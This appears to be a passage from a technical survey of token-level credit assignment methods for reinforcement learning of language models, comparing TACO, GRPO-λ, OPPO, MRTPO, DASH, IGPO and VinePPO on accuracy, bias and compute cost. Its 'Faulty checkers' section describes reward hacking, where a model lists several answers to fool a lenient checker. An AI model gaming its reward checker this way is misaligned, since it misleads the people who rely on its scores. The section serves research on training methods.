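Lou and colleagues object to any weighting by importance, because an important position may hold a wrong token. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in positively credited responses during the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. At each checkpoint it marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens in the responses they analysed, and GRPO reinforced every marked token. These counts don't show what share of the total credit went to errors.

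Their method, TACO, treats a token as suspect if it is much less likely than the model's typical choice in that state. Its risk score simplifies to

r = −log p − H(s) − log(1/α)

where p is the probability of the token that the model wrote and α is a threshold between 0 and 1. A rare token at an uncertain position gets a lower score than an equally rare token where the model was confident. If r is positive, TACO multiplies the token's credit by 1 − λ(1 − e⁻ʳ), where λ sets the maximum reduction. It does this only in responses with positive credit. The calculation uses probabilities from the ordinary training pass, so it requires almost no extra computation.

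TACO averaged 31.8% on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, against 28.6% for GRPO, and 43.8% against 40.6% on a 4-billion-parameter model. Its token score measures how rare a token is, not how much the token lowers the chance of success. Lou and colleagues call the score a proxy and keep the weights above zero so that useful rare tokens can still be reinforced.

The one-sided rule also favours common phrasing. Suppose the model writes "thus" 95% of the time and "hence" 5% of the time, the choice doesn't affect success, and the chance of success is 0.4. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, TACO reduces the credit for "hence" by about 20% after a success but leaves the penalty after a failure unchanged. The log-odds of "hence" fall by an average of 0.002 per response. These small decreases add up and exceed random drift after about 2,300 responses. TACO may therefore narrow the model's vocabulary as well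 as remove slips from correct responses.

### Credit by position

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, adapt the λ-weighting of PPO to GRPO without a critic. Their starting point is an exact rearrangement of PPO's update:

Σₜ Âₜ gₜ = Σₜ δₜ Σₗ λˡ gₜ₋ₗ

where gₜ is ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) and δₜ is the change in predicted value at token t. The right-hand side is an eligibility trace, a running record of earlier tokens in which older ones fade. When the value changes, the update credits the tokens in the trace.

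GRPO has no value predictions from which to compute δₜ, so Parthasarathi and colleagues use the response's uniform GRPO advantage for every δₜ. This removes the only term that distinguishes one token from another. With the same A everywhere, and before clipping, a token with m tokens after it gets

A · (1 − λᵐ⁺¹) / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.99, this is about 100A for tokens early in a long response, 64A for a token 100 positions from the end, and A for the last token. Tokens far from the end therefore get nearly the same credit, whether they belong to the opening phrase, the key idea or the clumsy algebra.

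A simpler variant multiplies each token's loss by the size of the trace at its position. This favours late tokens instead of early ones, with the first token getting A and late tokens about 100A. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that all of their variants significantly improved on GRPO. If favouring early tokens and favouring late tokens both help, better credit is an unlikely explanation. The improvement might instead come from a change in the effective step size.

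Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, *GRPO-λ* still scored more than 3 points higher than GRPO, and about 4.5 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper reports no significant difference in running time. Because the weights depend on a token's position and not on its wording, they don't systematically favour any phrase, but they also don't remove the noise in the credit that phrasing receives.

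### Which tokens the answer depends on

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, measure how strongly the final answer depends on each token. They replace one token of a finished response with a blank, leave everything else in place, and compute how much the model's probabilities for the final answer change:

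Iₜ = KL(P_answer ‖ P_answer with token t blanked)

where KL is the divergence between the two distributions. This takes one extra pass per token. A cheaper version adds a little random noise to the model's input representations, measures the change in the answer, and uses a single backward pass to estimate how much each token contributed.

The method rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each response, then lowers the credit of tokens that score below 0.4 and raises it for tokens above, up to three times for the top token. It then rescales the weights so that they average 1. Li, Kang and colleagues say that this threshold boosts about 60% of tokens, whereas Ruan and colleagues' replacement test marked only 7% to 12% as critical.

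The table shows average scores on mathematics tests, in percent. For the two larger models, a problem on some tests counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds.

| Credit | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (GRPO) | 51.3 | 57.3 | 47.8 |
| Random weights | 51.1 | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Entropy bonus | 52.5 | 57.9 | 48.9 |
| Noise and one backward pass | 53.2 | 59.2 | 49.2 |
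| Blanking each token | 53.7 | 59.5 | 49.7 |

The random-weight control shows that uneven credit doesn't help by itself. Blanking scored about 2 points higher than GRPO on all three models and about 1 point higher than the entropy bonus.

Li, Kang and colleagues also checked their scores on 500 responses with Ruan and colleagues' replacement test, using only the model's second choice as the replacement. Both versions of their score ranked far more of the critical tokens near the top than entropy did. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) warns that such analyses can remain correlational if they only rank positions or relate scores to final answers. A replacement test also measures dependence rather than advantage.

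Blanking a token approximates its advantage less closely than a replacement test does, because the rest of the response stays the same. Suppose a response makes a plan, carries it out, and writes "the total is 19" just before the answer. Blanking a word of the plan should change little, because the model can still copy the 19, but blanking the 19 could change a great deal, even though the model was almost certain to succeed by then. *Thought Anchors* found the same bias in tests that force an early answer, which favoured calculations over the plans behind them.

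The score also has no sign. If blanking the clumsy algebra raises the model's probability of the right answer, the answer distribution changes, so the clumsy algebra gets a high score and, in a correct response, extra positive credit. *EP-GRPO* (2026) criticizes token-level methods in general for weighting tokens by importance or promoting exploration without distinguishing tokens that helped from tokens that hurt.

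### Showing the model the answer

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, come closest to using the Bayes identity directly. They apply it to the odds of success, V/(1 − V), which each token multiplies by

λ* = P(aₜ | sₜ, success) / P(aₜ | sₜ, failure)

In the example, the key idea appears in 45% of successful attempts and in 2 of the 60 failed ones, or 3.3%, so the ratio λ* is 13.5. Multiplying the initial odds of success, 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, by this ratio gives odds of 9, or a value of 0.9. Starting with the odds from the group's success rate and multiplying by one such factor per token gives an estimated value at every position. Each token's credit is the change in value at that token.

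Neither probability can be observed, so OPPO uses a substitute for each. For the numerator, it puts the correct answer in the prompt, runs the finished response through the model one more time, and takes each token's probability. For the denominator, it uses the token's ordinary probability. To first order, the credit is V(1 − V) log λ, which shrinks as the outcome becomes certain.

The replacement in the denominator weakens the signal even if the numerator is perfect. The key idea's ratio becomes 2.25 instead of 13.5, so the odds rise only to 1.5 and the value to 0.6. Its credit is 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the clumsy algebra's is −0.03 instead of −0.1. Li, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is worst when V is near 0.5. In 200 responses, they also found that the gap between the summed credits and the reward minus the starting value grew steadily with response length.

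The numerator is a bigger concern, because a model that has seen the answer doesn't write the way it does when it succeeds without seeing it. It may reason backwards, skip a check it no longer needs, or phrase things differently. Suppose it opens with "Okay" 40% of the time when it sees the answer and 50% otherwise, and the opening has no effect on success. OPPO's formula then gives "Okay" a credit of −0.05 and "Let's see" +0.04. Applied directly, these credits lower the log-odds of "Okay" by an average of 0.024 per response. After 100 responses, the total decrease would be as large as the random drift under uniform credit, and after 10,000 it would be ten times as large as the drift.

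OPPO keeps only the size of each credit and takes the sign from the response's outcome, so every token of a correct response gets positive credit and every token of a wrong one gets negative credit. In the "Okay" case, this shrinks the average push about sixtyfold. The table shows how removing each component affects Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy, in percent.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
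|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | 76.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| Without the sign rule | 71.8 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Without the running value | 74.5 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| log λ alone | 73.6 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 54.0 | 46.4 |

Without the sign rule, OPPO did worse than GRPO on all three tests. Its reward rose quickly at first, then fell after about 150 steps as the model learned surface features that go with seeing the answer. VinePPO trains well with some negative credits in correct responses and some positive credits in wrong ones, so an accurate estimate of the advantage shouldn't need a sign rule. OPPO's need for one is good evidence that its signal is only correlated with the change in the chance of success.

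The sign rule can also make training favour the worse option. Suppose that after the key idea the model writes the clumsy algebra 10% of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 0.9 to 0.8, and otherwise writes cleaner algebra, which raises it to 0.91. Even if OPPO used these exact values, the clumsy version would have the larger credit, 0.1 against 0.01. Most responses succeed either way, so the sign rule gives the clumsy version an average credit of +0.06 and the clean one +0.01. Uniform credit would favour the clean version on average.

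The reported accuracy suggests that such cases don't dominate. OPPO beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks with both models trained. On MATH-500, OPPO scored 62.8% and GRPO 52.0% for responses longer than 1,024 tokens, but 89.2% and 88.5% for responses of up to 256 tokens. OPPO's lead on AIME 2024 is about one problem out of 30. OPPO did better still when a frozen 32-billion-parameter model scored the tokens, but that version also brings in knowledge from a stronger model.

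*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis et al., 2026) compares the model's next-token probabilities under the normal prompt with those after adding an instruction to give a wrong answer. It multiplies the response's credit at each token by a score for how much the two differ. In the paper's Bayesian interpretation, the wrong-answer prompt represents failure, but deliberately wrong answers differ from failed attempts at right ones. Li and colleagues found that the score was often outsized for the first token of a response, which frequently just begins an opening phrase. They reduced the problem by weighting tokens by rank, so that in every response the top token gets a weight of 1 and the median token 0.5. Their method beat GRPO and DAPO on image generation and on reasoning about images.

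### One replay for each checker

Some tasks have several automatic checkers, each with its own reward. A database query, for instance, may earn one reward for correct formatting, another for running without an error, and a third for returning the right result. An earlier method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group but still spreads it over all tokens. A well-formatted query with a wrong column can therefore earn positive credit on every token, although the formatting reward shouldn't give credit to the column.

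MRTPO, which Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, locates the tokens relevant to each checker. The model rereads its finished response with the information that all the checkers use in its prompt, such as the required format, the error message and the reference query. It then rereads the response once more for each checker, without that checker's information. The relevance qₜ of position t is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1, between the two sets of next-token probabilities. Each reward's credit is then multiplied by

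wₜ = (1 − β) + β · qₜ / (mean of q over the response)

where β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the credit that follows relevance. In one example, a response reads from a table called "telefone" that doesn't exist. MRTPO puts the penalties mainly on that name and on the selected columns, and the credit for formatting on the tags.

The distance depends on both sets of probabilities and not directly on the token the model wrote. With fixed information such as a reference query, the weight therefore depends little on which token was chosen, as with entropy. A token can also be relevant to the reference without changing the chance of success. If the reference query abbreviates a table's name as "T1" and the response uses "a", seeing the reference should change the model's predictions at each abbreviation, though both queries return the same result. Even an irrelevant phrase receives at least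 1 − β of the credit from every reward.

On database queries, MRTPO averaged 68.6% accuracy against GDPO's 67.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and 73.2% against 71.6% with a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's gain is within the spread between GDPO's runs, while the larger model's is well outside it. MRTPO also gained 1.2 and 0.7 points on following detailed instructions, and 0.8 and 1.6 points on two sets of tool-use tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

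### Turns that an agent cites

Agents often have to summarize their own history when it outgrows their context limit, and these summaries provide a different kind of credit signal without extra rollouts. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026), the agent's summaries cite the earlier turns that held critical evidence, and these citations determine which turns get extra credit.

A model rewarded for citing could learn to cite everything. Yin and colleagues therefore compare citations across the group, matching turns that do nearly the same thing, such as searches that retrieve largely the same documents. The weights on a cited turn's advantage are as follows.

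| Attempt | Who cites a matching turn | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | At least two successful attempts and no failed ones | Highest |
| Successful | At least one failed attempt | 1 |
| Successful | Any other case | β, above 1 |
| Failed | At least two failed attempts and no successful ones | 1 or more |
| Failed | Any other case | 1 |

Uncited turns keep a weight of 1, and every token in a turn gets that turn's weight. Filler tokens therefore never get less than uniform credit, and those in a cited turn may get more.

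Comparing how often a turn appears in successes and failures gives a rough, count-based version of λ*. Unlike the identity, it ignores the state in which the agent took the turn. Suppose an agent must first find a person's birthplace and then search for someone who died there. Only attempts that get the first search right reach the second, so the second may look decisive even if every agent that gets that far would make the same search. Yin and colleagues rule out this kind of dependence by assuming that turns contribute independently to the outcome.

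The counts are also small, so a useless turn can get the highest weight by chance. For example, if each attempt in a group of eight with four successes has a 30% chance of citing a useless search, that search meets the condition for the highest weight about 8% of the time. A turn that only one successful attempt cites gets β, but a turn that only one failed attempt cites gets 1, so a kind of turn that the agent tends to cite can become more common without helping.

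On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, *Self-Credit* beat the strongest competing method by 8.5 points with Qwen3-8B and by 5.6 with Qwen3-32B. It led by 4.9 and 4.7 points on two sets of research tasks. One competitor summarizes in the same way but gives uniform credit, so the summaries alone don't explain the gains. Removing parts of the method showed that the comparison within the group mattered at every model size, and that its most important part was the stronger penalty for turns repeated only in failed attempts.

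## Whether finer credit reduces the reinforcement of incidental content

Most of the results so far are accuracy scores, which do not measure changes in filler, style or formatting. A method can raise accuracy by teaching the key idea faster while a verbal tic spreads as quickly as before. A direct test would train one model with uniform credit and another with finer credit, then count a particular kind of content in each model's responses. No published study appears to have done this for a habit known to be neutral. Cheng and colleagues measured which types of token gain probability, but they compared GRPO with training on correct responses alone, not with a finer method. The other measurements cover response length, unnecessary steps and hesitation phrases.

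### What shorter responses can show

Shorter responses do not necessarily contain less filler, because length includes both filler and useful work. *TreeRPO* and SSVPO both reported responses about 18% shorter, but Lou and colleagues found that TACO raised accuracy while producing longer responses than the methods they compared it with.

Accurate credit would also leave habits that don't affect success as common as before. If finer credit shortens responses, either the lost text was lowering the chance of success, for instance by using up the token limit, or the method has a built-in bias against such text.

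Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a preference into RECAP, the method they present in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*. A language model labels how the steps of a response depend on each other: one step may support another, give it context or only restate it. Starting from the final answer, RECAP passes responsibility backwards along these links, except where a step only restates an earlier one. It then combines each step's responsibility with the step's effect on the model's confidence in the correct answer to raise or lower the step's GRPO credit.

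With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RECAP's responses were 8% to 31% shorter than GRPO's on four mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy was 2.0 to 3.7 points higher. Zhou and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to fewer reasoning operations and dead ends. The wording within steps did not become much tighter.

Suppose the model has found the key idea and will succeed 90% of the time whether it restates the idea or moves on, so both choices have zero advantage. Uniform credit averages 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5. If RECAP multiplies this by 0.5 for restating and by 1.5 for moving on, and the model chooses each half the time, the log-odds of moving on rise by 0.125 per response. After a bad mistake that cuts the chance of success to 0.1, uniform credit averages −0.3, and the same weights push the model towards restating. RECAP should therefore discourage repetition most in responses that are going well.

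In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could delete steps from a response without harming accuracy. To score a step, they fine-tune a copy of the model to be less likely to write that step, then measure how much the copy's confidence in its answer changes. They took 50 correct responses, deleted increasing shares of the lowest-scoring steps, and checked whether the model still answered correctly from the remaining text. Accuracy stayed higher than when they chose steps by attention or entropy, especially when they deleted many. The test shows that the score finds removable steps, but because the responses came from the model before training, it doesn't show that training leaves fewer of them.

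The training method IGPO uses a separately trained model to predict which steps score high, so it contrasts with methods that have no step scorer. Its reward is lower for correct responses that are longer than other responses to the same problem. TLMRE, an earlier method, uses the same kind of reward with uniform credit, which makes it the most useful comparison. *ATTNPO* (2026) instead reduces positive credit for steps that receive little attention from the final solution. The table shows average accuracy and response length on six mathematics benchmarks for models of two sizes.

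| Method | Accuracy, 1.5B (%) | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B (%) | Tokens, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.5 | 7,754 | 69.4 | 6,557 |
| TLMRE | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| ATTNPO | 61.8 | 3,114 | 73.1 | 2,922 |
| IGPO | 62.9 | 3,319 | 73.9 | 2,491 |

The length penalty shortened responses substantially even with uniform credit. Step-level credit shortened them by a further 18% on the smaller model and 41% on the larger one, with almost no change in accuracy. This is the best evidence that finer credit can remove text a model doesn't need. A model that grades reasoning also rated IGPO's responses as less redundant than ATTNPO's, but that comparison didn't include uniform credit.

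IGPO also has a built-in preference for high-scoring steps. In correct responses, it shrinks the positive credit of low-scoring steps and cancels the negative credit of high-scoring ones. Other methods apply similar rules. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) masks the credit of low-confidence steps in correct responses, and *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer to a higher level than after any earlier step.

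### Using the model's own intermediate answers

A reasoning model often states an answer, keeps checking, and sometimes abandons a correct one. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses these intermediate answers to locate unnecessary reasoning. Its method, DASH, searches a response for boxed results and phrases such as "the answer is X", compares each stated answer with the known one, and cuts the response at each of these points. A response has drifted if it contains the right answer but ends with a wrong one.

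DASH gives credit according to the answer that ends each segment. If that answer is right, the segment gets positive credit, which shrinks when the model confirms the same answer repeatedly. If it is wrong, the segment gets negative credit, which grows along the segment to as much as three times its initial size. In the earlier group of ten responses, GRPO gave −0.82 to every token of a wrong response. The table shows the credit DASH would give a drifted response if that response's advantage were also −0.82.

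| Part of the response | Uniform credit | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning up to the first answer, which is right | −0.82 | Small and positive |
| First re-check, which confirms it | −0.82 | +0.82 |
| Second re-check, which confirms it again | −0.82 | Positive, but smaller |
| Reconsideration that ends in a wrong answer | −0.82 | −0.82, growing to −2.46 |

Drifted responses also earn a partial reward, which is larger when less text follows the drift.

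The rule treats the drift sensibly but not the re-checks. Confirming a right answer barely changes the chance of success, so its true advantage is close to zero, yet the first re-check gets full positive credit, as it would under GRPO in a correct response. When a wrong response states only one answer, at the end, DASH assigns no credit to the reasoning before it, so such responses no longer offset the updates from correct ones. Losing that offset tends to favour template and formatting tokens, and accuracy fell when Cheng and colleagues put right and wrong responses in separate mini-batches.

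Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 16,500 mathematics problems. They added DASH to GRPO and to DR-GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation and weights tokens equally regardless of response length. They also tried GRPO with a bonus for short correct responses. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
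|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.9 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
| DR-GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

DASH raised GRPO's average accuracy by 0.5 points and DR-GRPO's by 1.3. Lee and colleagues claim that DASH achieved the best accuracy on AIME 2025, where drift was most common, but DR-GRPO scored 2.8 points higher there without DASH. On two other models, DASH improved on GRPO by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

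The ablations, run with GRPO, weaken the case for segment credit. The partial reward changes the score of the whole response, and removing it lowered the average the most, to 54.6%. Removing any one of the other three components lowered it to between 55.3% and 56.8%. All four versions with a component removed did worse than plain GRPO.

DASH's responses were nearly the same length as DR-GRPO's (0.03% longer), but their content differed. Lee and colleagues counted phrases that signal hesitation or a change of plan. Abandoned approaches fell by 41%, from 1.80 to 1.07 per response, and hedging phrases such as "wait" and "hmm" fell by 14%. Statements that something is contradictory or impossible rose by 13%.

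These counts are the closest any of these studies comes to measuring habits of phrasing, but a listed phrase isn't necessarily filler. The list for abandonment includes "alternatively", which opened both a useless step and a decisive one in the response that Du and colleagues examined. Lee and colleagues interpret the extra contradictions as productive self-monitoring, but on AIME 2025 contradictions rose by a third while accuracy fell.

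Hedging is the best candidate for a neutral habit. Before training, correct and incorrect responses of similar length contained hedging phrases at about the same rate, roughly 0.5 per 100 words. A neutral habit would produce this pattern, but so would one that helps in some places and hurts in others. The comparison also includes no measure of spread across training runs, so the 14% fall could be drift.

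### Filler inside a credited segment

Most of the finer methods still give filler the same credit as the rest of its step or segment. DASH is an extreme case because it gives one credit value to all the tokens before the model's first answer, even if there are 6,000 of them.

The results for RECAP fit this limit. RECAP distinguishes between steps but not between tokens in a step, and the model learned to write fewer steps without wording them more concisely. Accurate token-level credit would not make the wording more concise either, because neutral wording would get zero credit. It would stop training from randomly reinforcing or discouraging that wording, but token counts can't measure this effect.

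### Noise on neutral tokens

Finer credit still raises or lowers the probability of neutral tokens at random, because every estimate contains noise. Lou and colleagues tested how much removing noise helps in a synthetic decision problem where each step has its own visible reward. Credit from each step's own reward beat uniform credit in every setting, and the gap grew with longer sequences, rarer good actions and smaller groups. Language models have no such step rewards, so the result indicates how much perfect information would help rather than how well estimates work.

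Li, Kang and colleagues formalize the noise argument for their method of blanking tokens. They sketch a proof that if blanking a token leaves the final answer unchanged, reducing its weight to a small number ε multiplies its squared gradient noise by ε². The proof sketch includes no measurement of any habit.

One of their more informative ablations reduced the weight of low-scoring tokens without boosting high-scoring ones. It scored 70.1% on MATH, against 75.8% for plain GRPO and 78.1% for a balanced version. If noise on unimportant tokens were the main obstacle, reducing their weight should have helped by itself. One possible explanation is that the method rescales the weights to average 1, so the weight it takes from most tokens goes to a few and amplifies the noise in those few tokens' credit.

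### Spread through shared parameters

Even exact credit would not stop an update to one token from changing the probabilities of others, the coupling that Cheng and colleagues measured. This effect can be large. Li, Bai and colleagues trained models with IGPO only on mathematics, but the learned preference for brevity carried over to programming problems, graduate-level science questions and general knowledge questions, where responses became 35% to 61% shorter. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 1.3 points on the science questions and barely changed on the other two sets.

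Li, Bai and colleagues probably welcomed this kind of spread, but the same mechanism could also spread a word from places where it is useful to places where it does nothing. DASH rewards segments in which the model finds and corrects an error, which could also teach the model to announce contradictions where there are none. This may have happened on AIME 2025, but Lee and colleagues did not test whether it did.

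### Faulty checkers

Value is the expected reward, which equals the chance of being right only if the checker is correct. Suppose a checker accepts any response that contains the right answer. A model with a 0.4 chance of solving the problem writes a sentence listing several possible answers, and its expected reward rises to 0.8. The true advantage of that sentence is +0.4. The sentence is a trick, but it isn't incidental content, because it changes the reward.

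Accurate credit therefore reinforces the trick. Auxiliary rollouts from before and after the sentence would show the rise from 0.4 to 0.8 and give the sentence nearly all the credit. Uniform credit gives the same average update but adds noise from the rest of the response. So with finer credit the model should learn the trick sooner, for the same reason it learns the key idea sooner, and preventing this requires a better checker.

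No published comparison appears to have trained models with finer credit methods against a deliberately faulty checker. The reward-hacking experiments by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues used a learned scoring model and don't compare ways of dividing its score among tokens.

Some credit methods measure progress by the model's confidence in an answer instead of the checker's verdict. Li, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this confidence can be a poor guide to what the checker accepts. Under their method, a formatting trick that exploits the checker without changing the model's answer would earn no bonus but would still receive part of the response's positive credit. DASH introduces another loophole, because it gives a partial reward to a response that states several answers if one of them is right.

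### An experiment with a marker phrase

A direct test would track a deliberately neutral phrase. Researchers could fine-tune a model to open half its responses with "Let me begin" and half with "Let me start", regardless of the problem. They would then train copies with each credit method and record how far the split moves from 50%.

The choice of opening must not affect the chance of success. If one opening raised that chance by only 0.01, this would add 25 units to the log-odds after 10,000 responses, about as much as random drift under uniform credit. Measuring a difference that small with confidence takes roughly 77,000 continuations of each opening. It is cleaner to block the model from attending to the opening while it writes the rest, so that the choice cannot affect the outcome.

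If credit were exact, the opening would get zero credit in every response, so only updates from other tokens could move the split. A control run that leaves the opening out of the loss but credits everything else in the same way would measure that effect. For each method, a shift in the same direction across many runs would indicate bias, such as the push against rare wording that TACO's formula implies, while a wide scatter around 50% would indicate noise. With 20 runs per method, a twofold difference in scatter would be detectable about 85% of the time. A second version with a phrase that starts at 5% would test the methods that treat rare tokens differently.

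The methods should be compared at equal computation, which changes the prediction for VinePPO. With five steps of equal length and K = 9, the auxiliary rollouts add 27 response lengths to each training response, so the computation that produces 10,000 training responses under uniform credit produces 357 under VinePPO. The table uses the five-step example and counts only generated tokens as computation. The pushes are in the same units as before, and the last row compares drift with learning.

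| | Uniform credit | VinePPO, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | 10,000 | 357 |
| Total push on the key idea | 1,000 | 36 |
| Typical drift of the opening | 24 | 2.2 |
| Drift as a share of the push | 2.4% | 6.1% |

The opening should drift much less under VinePPO than under uniform credit in absolute terms, but more relative to how much the model learns. The relative comparison changes for a marker that the model uses either in every step or not at all. By the same calculation, the marker's drift relative to learning is equal under the two methods at about six steps, and about four times as large under uniform credit at 100 steps. The experiment should therefore include both a single opening and a repeated marker, and compare models at equal accuracy as well as equal computation.

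In a final condition, researchers could make the checker wrongly accept 5% of wrong responses that contain one of the two openings. At a success rate of 0.4, this would give that opening a real advantage of 0.03 in expected reward. Uniform credit would then raise its log-odds by 75 units over 10,000 responses, about three times the random drift. Every method with accurate credit should make that opening more common. If a method did not, its stable split in the main experiment could mean that it barely updates openings.

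## What the methods cost

To get finer credit, an algorithm has to generate more text, pass the finished response through a model again, or keep a second model in memory. Auxiliary rollouts are usually the most expensive of these. Suppose a response has S segments of equal length, and the algorithm samples K rollouts from the start of each. A rollout from the first segment is as long as the whole response, and one from the last segment is 1/S as long. Measured in lengths of the original response, the extra generation is

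K · (1 + (S − 1)/S + … + 1/S) = K(S + 1)/2 ≈ SK/2

With K = 9, the continuations total about 45 times the response's length for 10 segments and about 450 times for 100. The multiple depends on the number of segments, not their length. VinePPO samples K continuations only at step boundaries, not at every token as Zhang states, so a 500-token response with ten steps needs 90 rollouts rather than 4,500.

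The formula also applies to testing single tokens, with each token as its own segment. Lin and colleagues sampled 64 continuations after each token, which took 7.6 million extra tokens per MATH response. The formula gives the same number for a response of about 490 tokens.

The table applies the same accounting to the other methods.

| Method | Extra generation per response | Extra passes over the response |
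|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit | None | None |
| PPO's critic | None | One to predict values, plus training the critic |
| VinePPO, SPO-chain | About SK/2 response lengths | None |
| SPO-tree | None, since all branches are training data | None |
| PROVER | 2% to 17% on average | None, but a judge model reads the attempts |
| Entropy selection, TACO | None | None |
| OPPO | None | One |
| MRTPO | None | One, plus one per checker |
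| Blanking each token | None | One per token |

Most of the signals computed from existing responses need no more than one or two extra passes. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so one extra forward pass adds about a third to the computation needed to train on a response once. Blanking each token separately is the exception because it takes thousands of passes for a long response. Li, Kang and colleagues therefore also built a version that uses a single backward pass.

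A critic mainly requires extra memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model's critic at 112 GB, including its optimizer. That is 16 bytes per parameter, enough for the weight, its gradient and the two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps, at four bytes each. At that rate, a full-sized critic for a 14-billion-parameter policy takes 224 GB. The pair of 1.7-billion-parameter critics that Liu and colleagues used for such a policy takes about 54 GB.

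### VinePPO's running times

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured much smaller slowdowns than a 45-fold increase in generated text would suggest. The table shows their figures for MATH, where each iteration trains on 512 responses.

| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, seconds per iteration | 80 | 312 |
| VinePPO, seconds per iteration | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in iterations needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
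| Reduction in total time needed to match it | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

VinePPO's iterations took almost 5 times as long as PPO's on the smaller model and almost twice as long on the larger one, but it needed so many fewer of them that it finished sooner. On the larger model it needed 2.8 times fewer iterations, and dividing that by the slowdown of 1.87 gives the reported speedup of 1.5. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 1.9, but the reported speedup is 3.0. The difference could be because VinePPO's early iterations were faster than its average. The averages alone support only a speedup of 1.9.

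The slowdown is modest because generating a token takes much less time than training on it. Training requires a forward and a backward pass, and Kazemnejad and colleagues' algorithm goes over each batch twice, as PPO does for its critic. Generation needs no backward pass, and inference software handles many rollouts at once. Kazemnejad and colleagues still describe generation as computationally demanding, and it does slow their iterations. They report up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight H100 GPUs with the 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, the extra 271 seconds per iteration are enough to generate about 16,000 tokens per training response, or 45 times the length of a 350-token response. The formula and the measured times are therefore compatible if their MATH responses were a few hundred tokens long.

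### Rollouts or more responses?

The running times compare VinePPO with PPO, not with uniform credit. Uniform credit needs neither extra rollouts nor a critic, so a developer could use the same computation to sample many more whole responses. The noise on incidental tokens would average out over those additional responses.

The following break-even estimate is an illustration, not a published result. Let the cost of generating a token be 1 and the cost of training on it be r. Per token of training data, uniform credit costs 1 + r, and credit from rollouts costs 1 + r + SK/2. A fixed budget buys responses in inverse proportion to this cost. The noise that remains on an incidental token, relative to what the model learns, therefore has a variance proportional to the variance per response times the cost per response. A step that changes nothing has a variance of V(1 − V) under uniform credit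 and 2V(1 − V)/K with rollouts, so rollouts win if

(2/K) · (1 + r + SK/2) < 1 + r

which simplifies to

S < (1 + r)(1 − 2/K)

The table gives the smallest r at which rollouts win.

| Segments | K = 3 | K = 9 | K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 29 | 12 | 10 |
| 100 | 299 | 128 | 106 |

With ten segments (S = 10) and K = 9, rollouts are the better use of compute only if training on a token takes about 12 times as much compute as generating it (r ≈ 12). With K = 1 or 2, rollouts are never the better use. A larger K helps because it gives a more precise estimate for the same fixed compute spent generating and training on the original response, but r must exceed S − 1 however large K is. The earlier calculation for the marker phrase counted only generated tokens (r = 0), which is why a single opening drifted more under VinePPO relative to learning.

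The measured iteration times can be used to compare rollouts with uniform credit without knowing the number of segments. With K = 9, rollouts cut the variance by a factor of 4.5, so they are more efficient than uniform credit if an iteration takes less than 4.5 times as long. Kazemnejad and colleagues give iteration times only for PPO and VinePPO. An iteration with uniform credit should take at most as long as one with PPO, and at least half as long, the lower bound being the case where the critic takes up half of PPO's time. On that estimate, VinePPO's iterations were 1.9 to 3.7 times as long as uniform credit's on the 7-billion-parameter model, and 4.75 to 9.5 times as long on the 1.1-billion-parameter model. If responses had ten steps, these times imply an r of 15 to 51 for the larger model and 4 to 11 for the smaller one.

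By this measure, rollouts were worth running on the larger model but not on the smaller one. The difference may not be due to size, because the two models were trained on different GPUs, with the training distributed differently. VinePPO's 5-point lead over GRPO on MATH with the smaller model doesn't contradict the estimate, because GRPO was given no extra responses to make up for VinePPO's rollouts.

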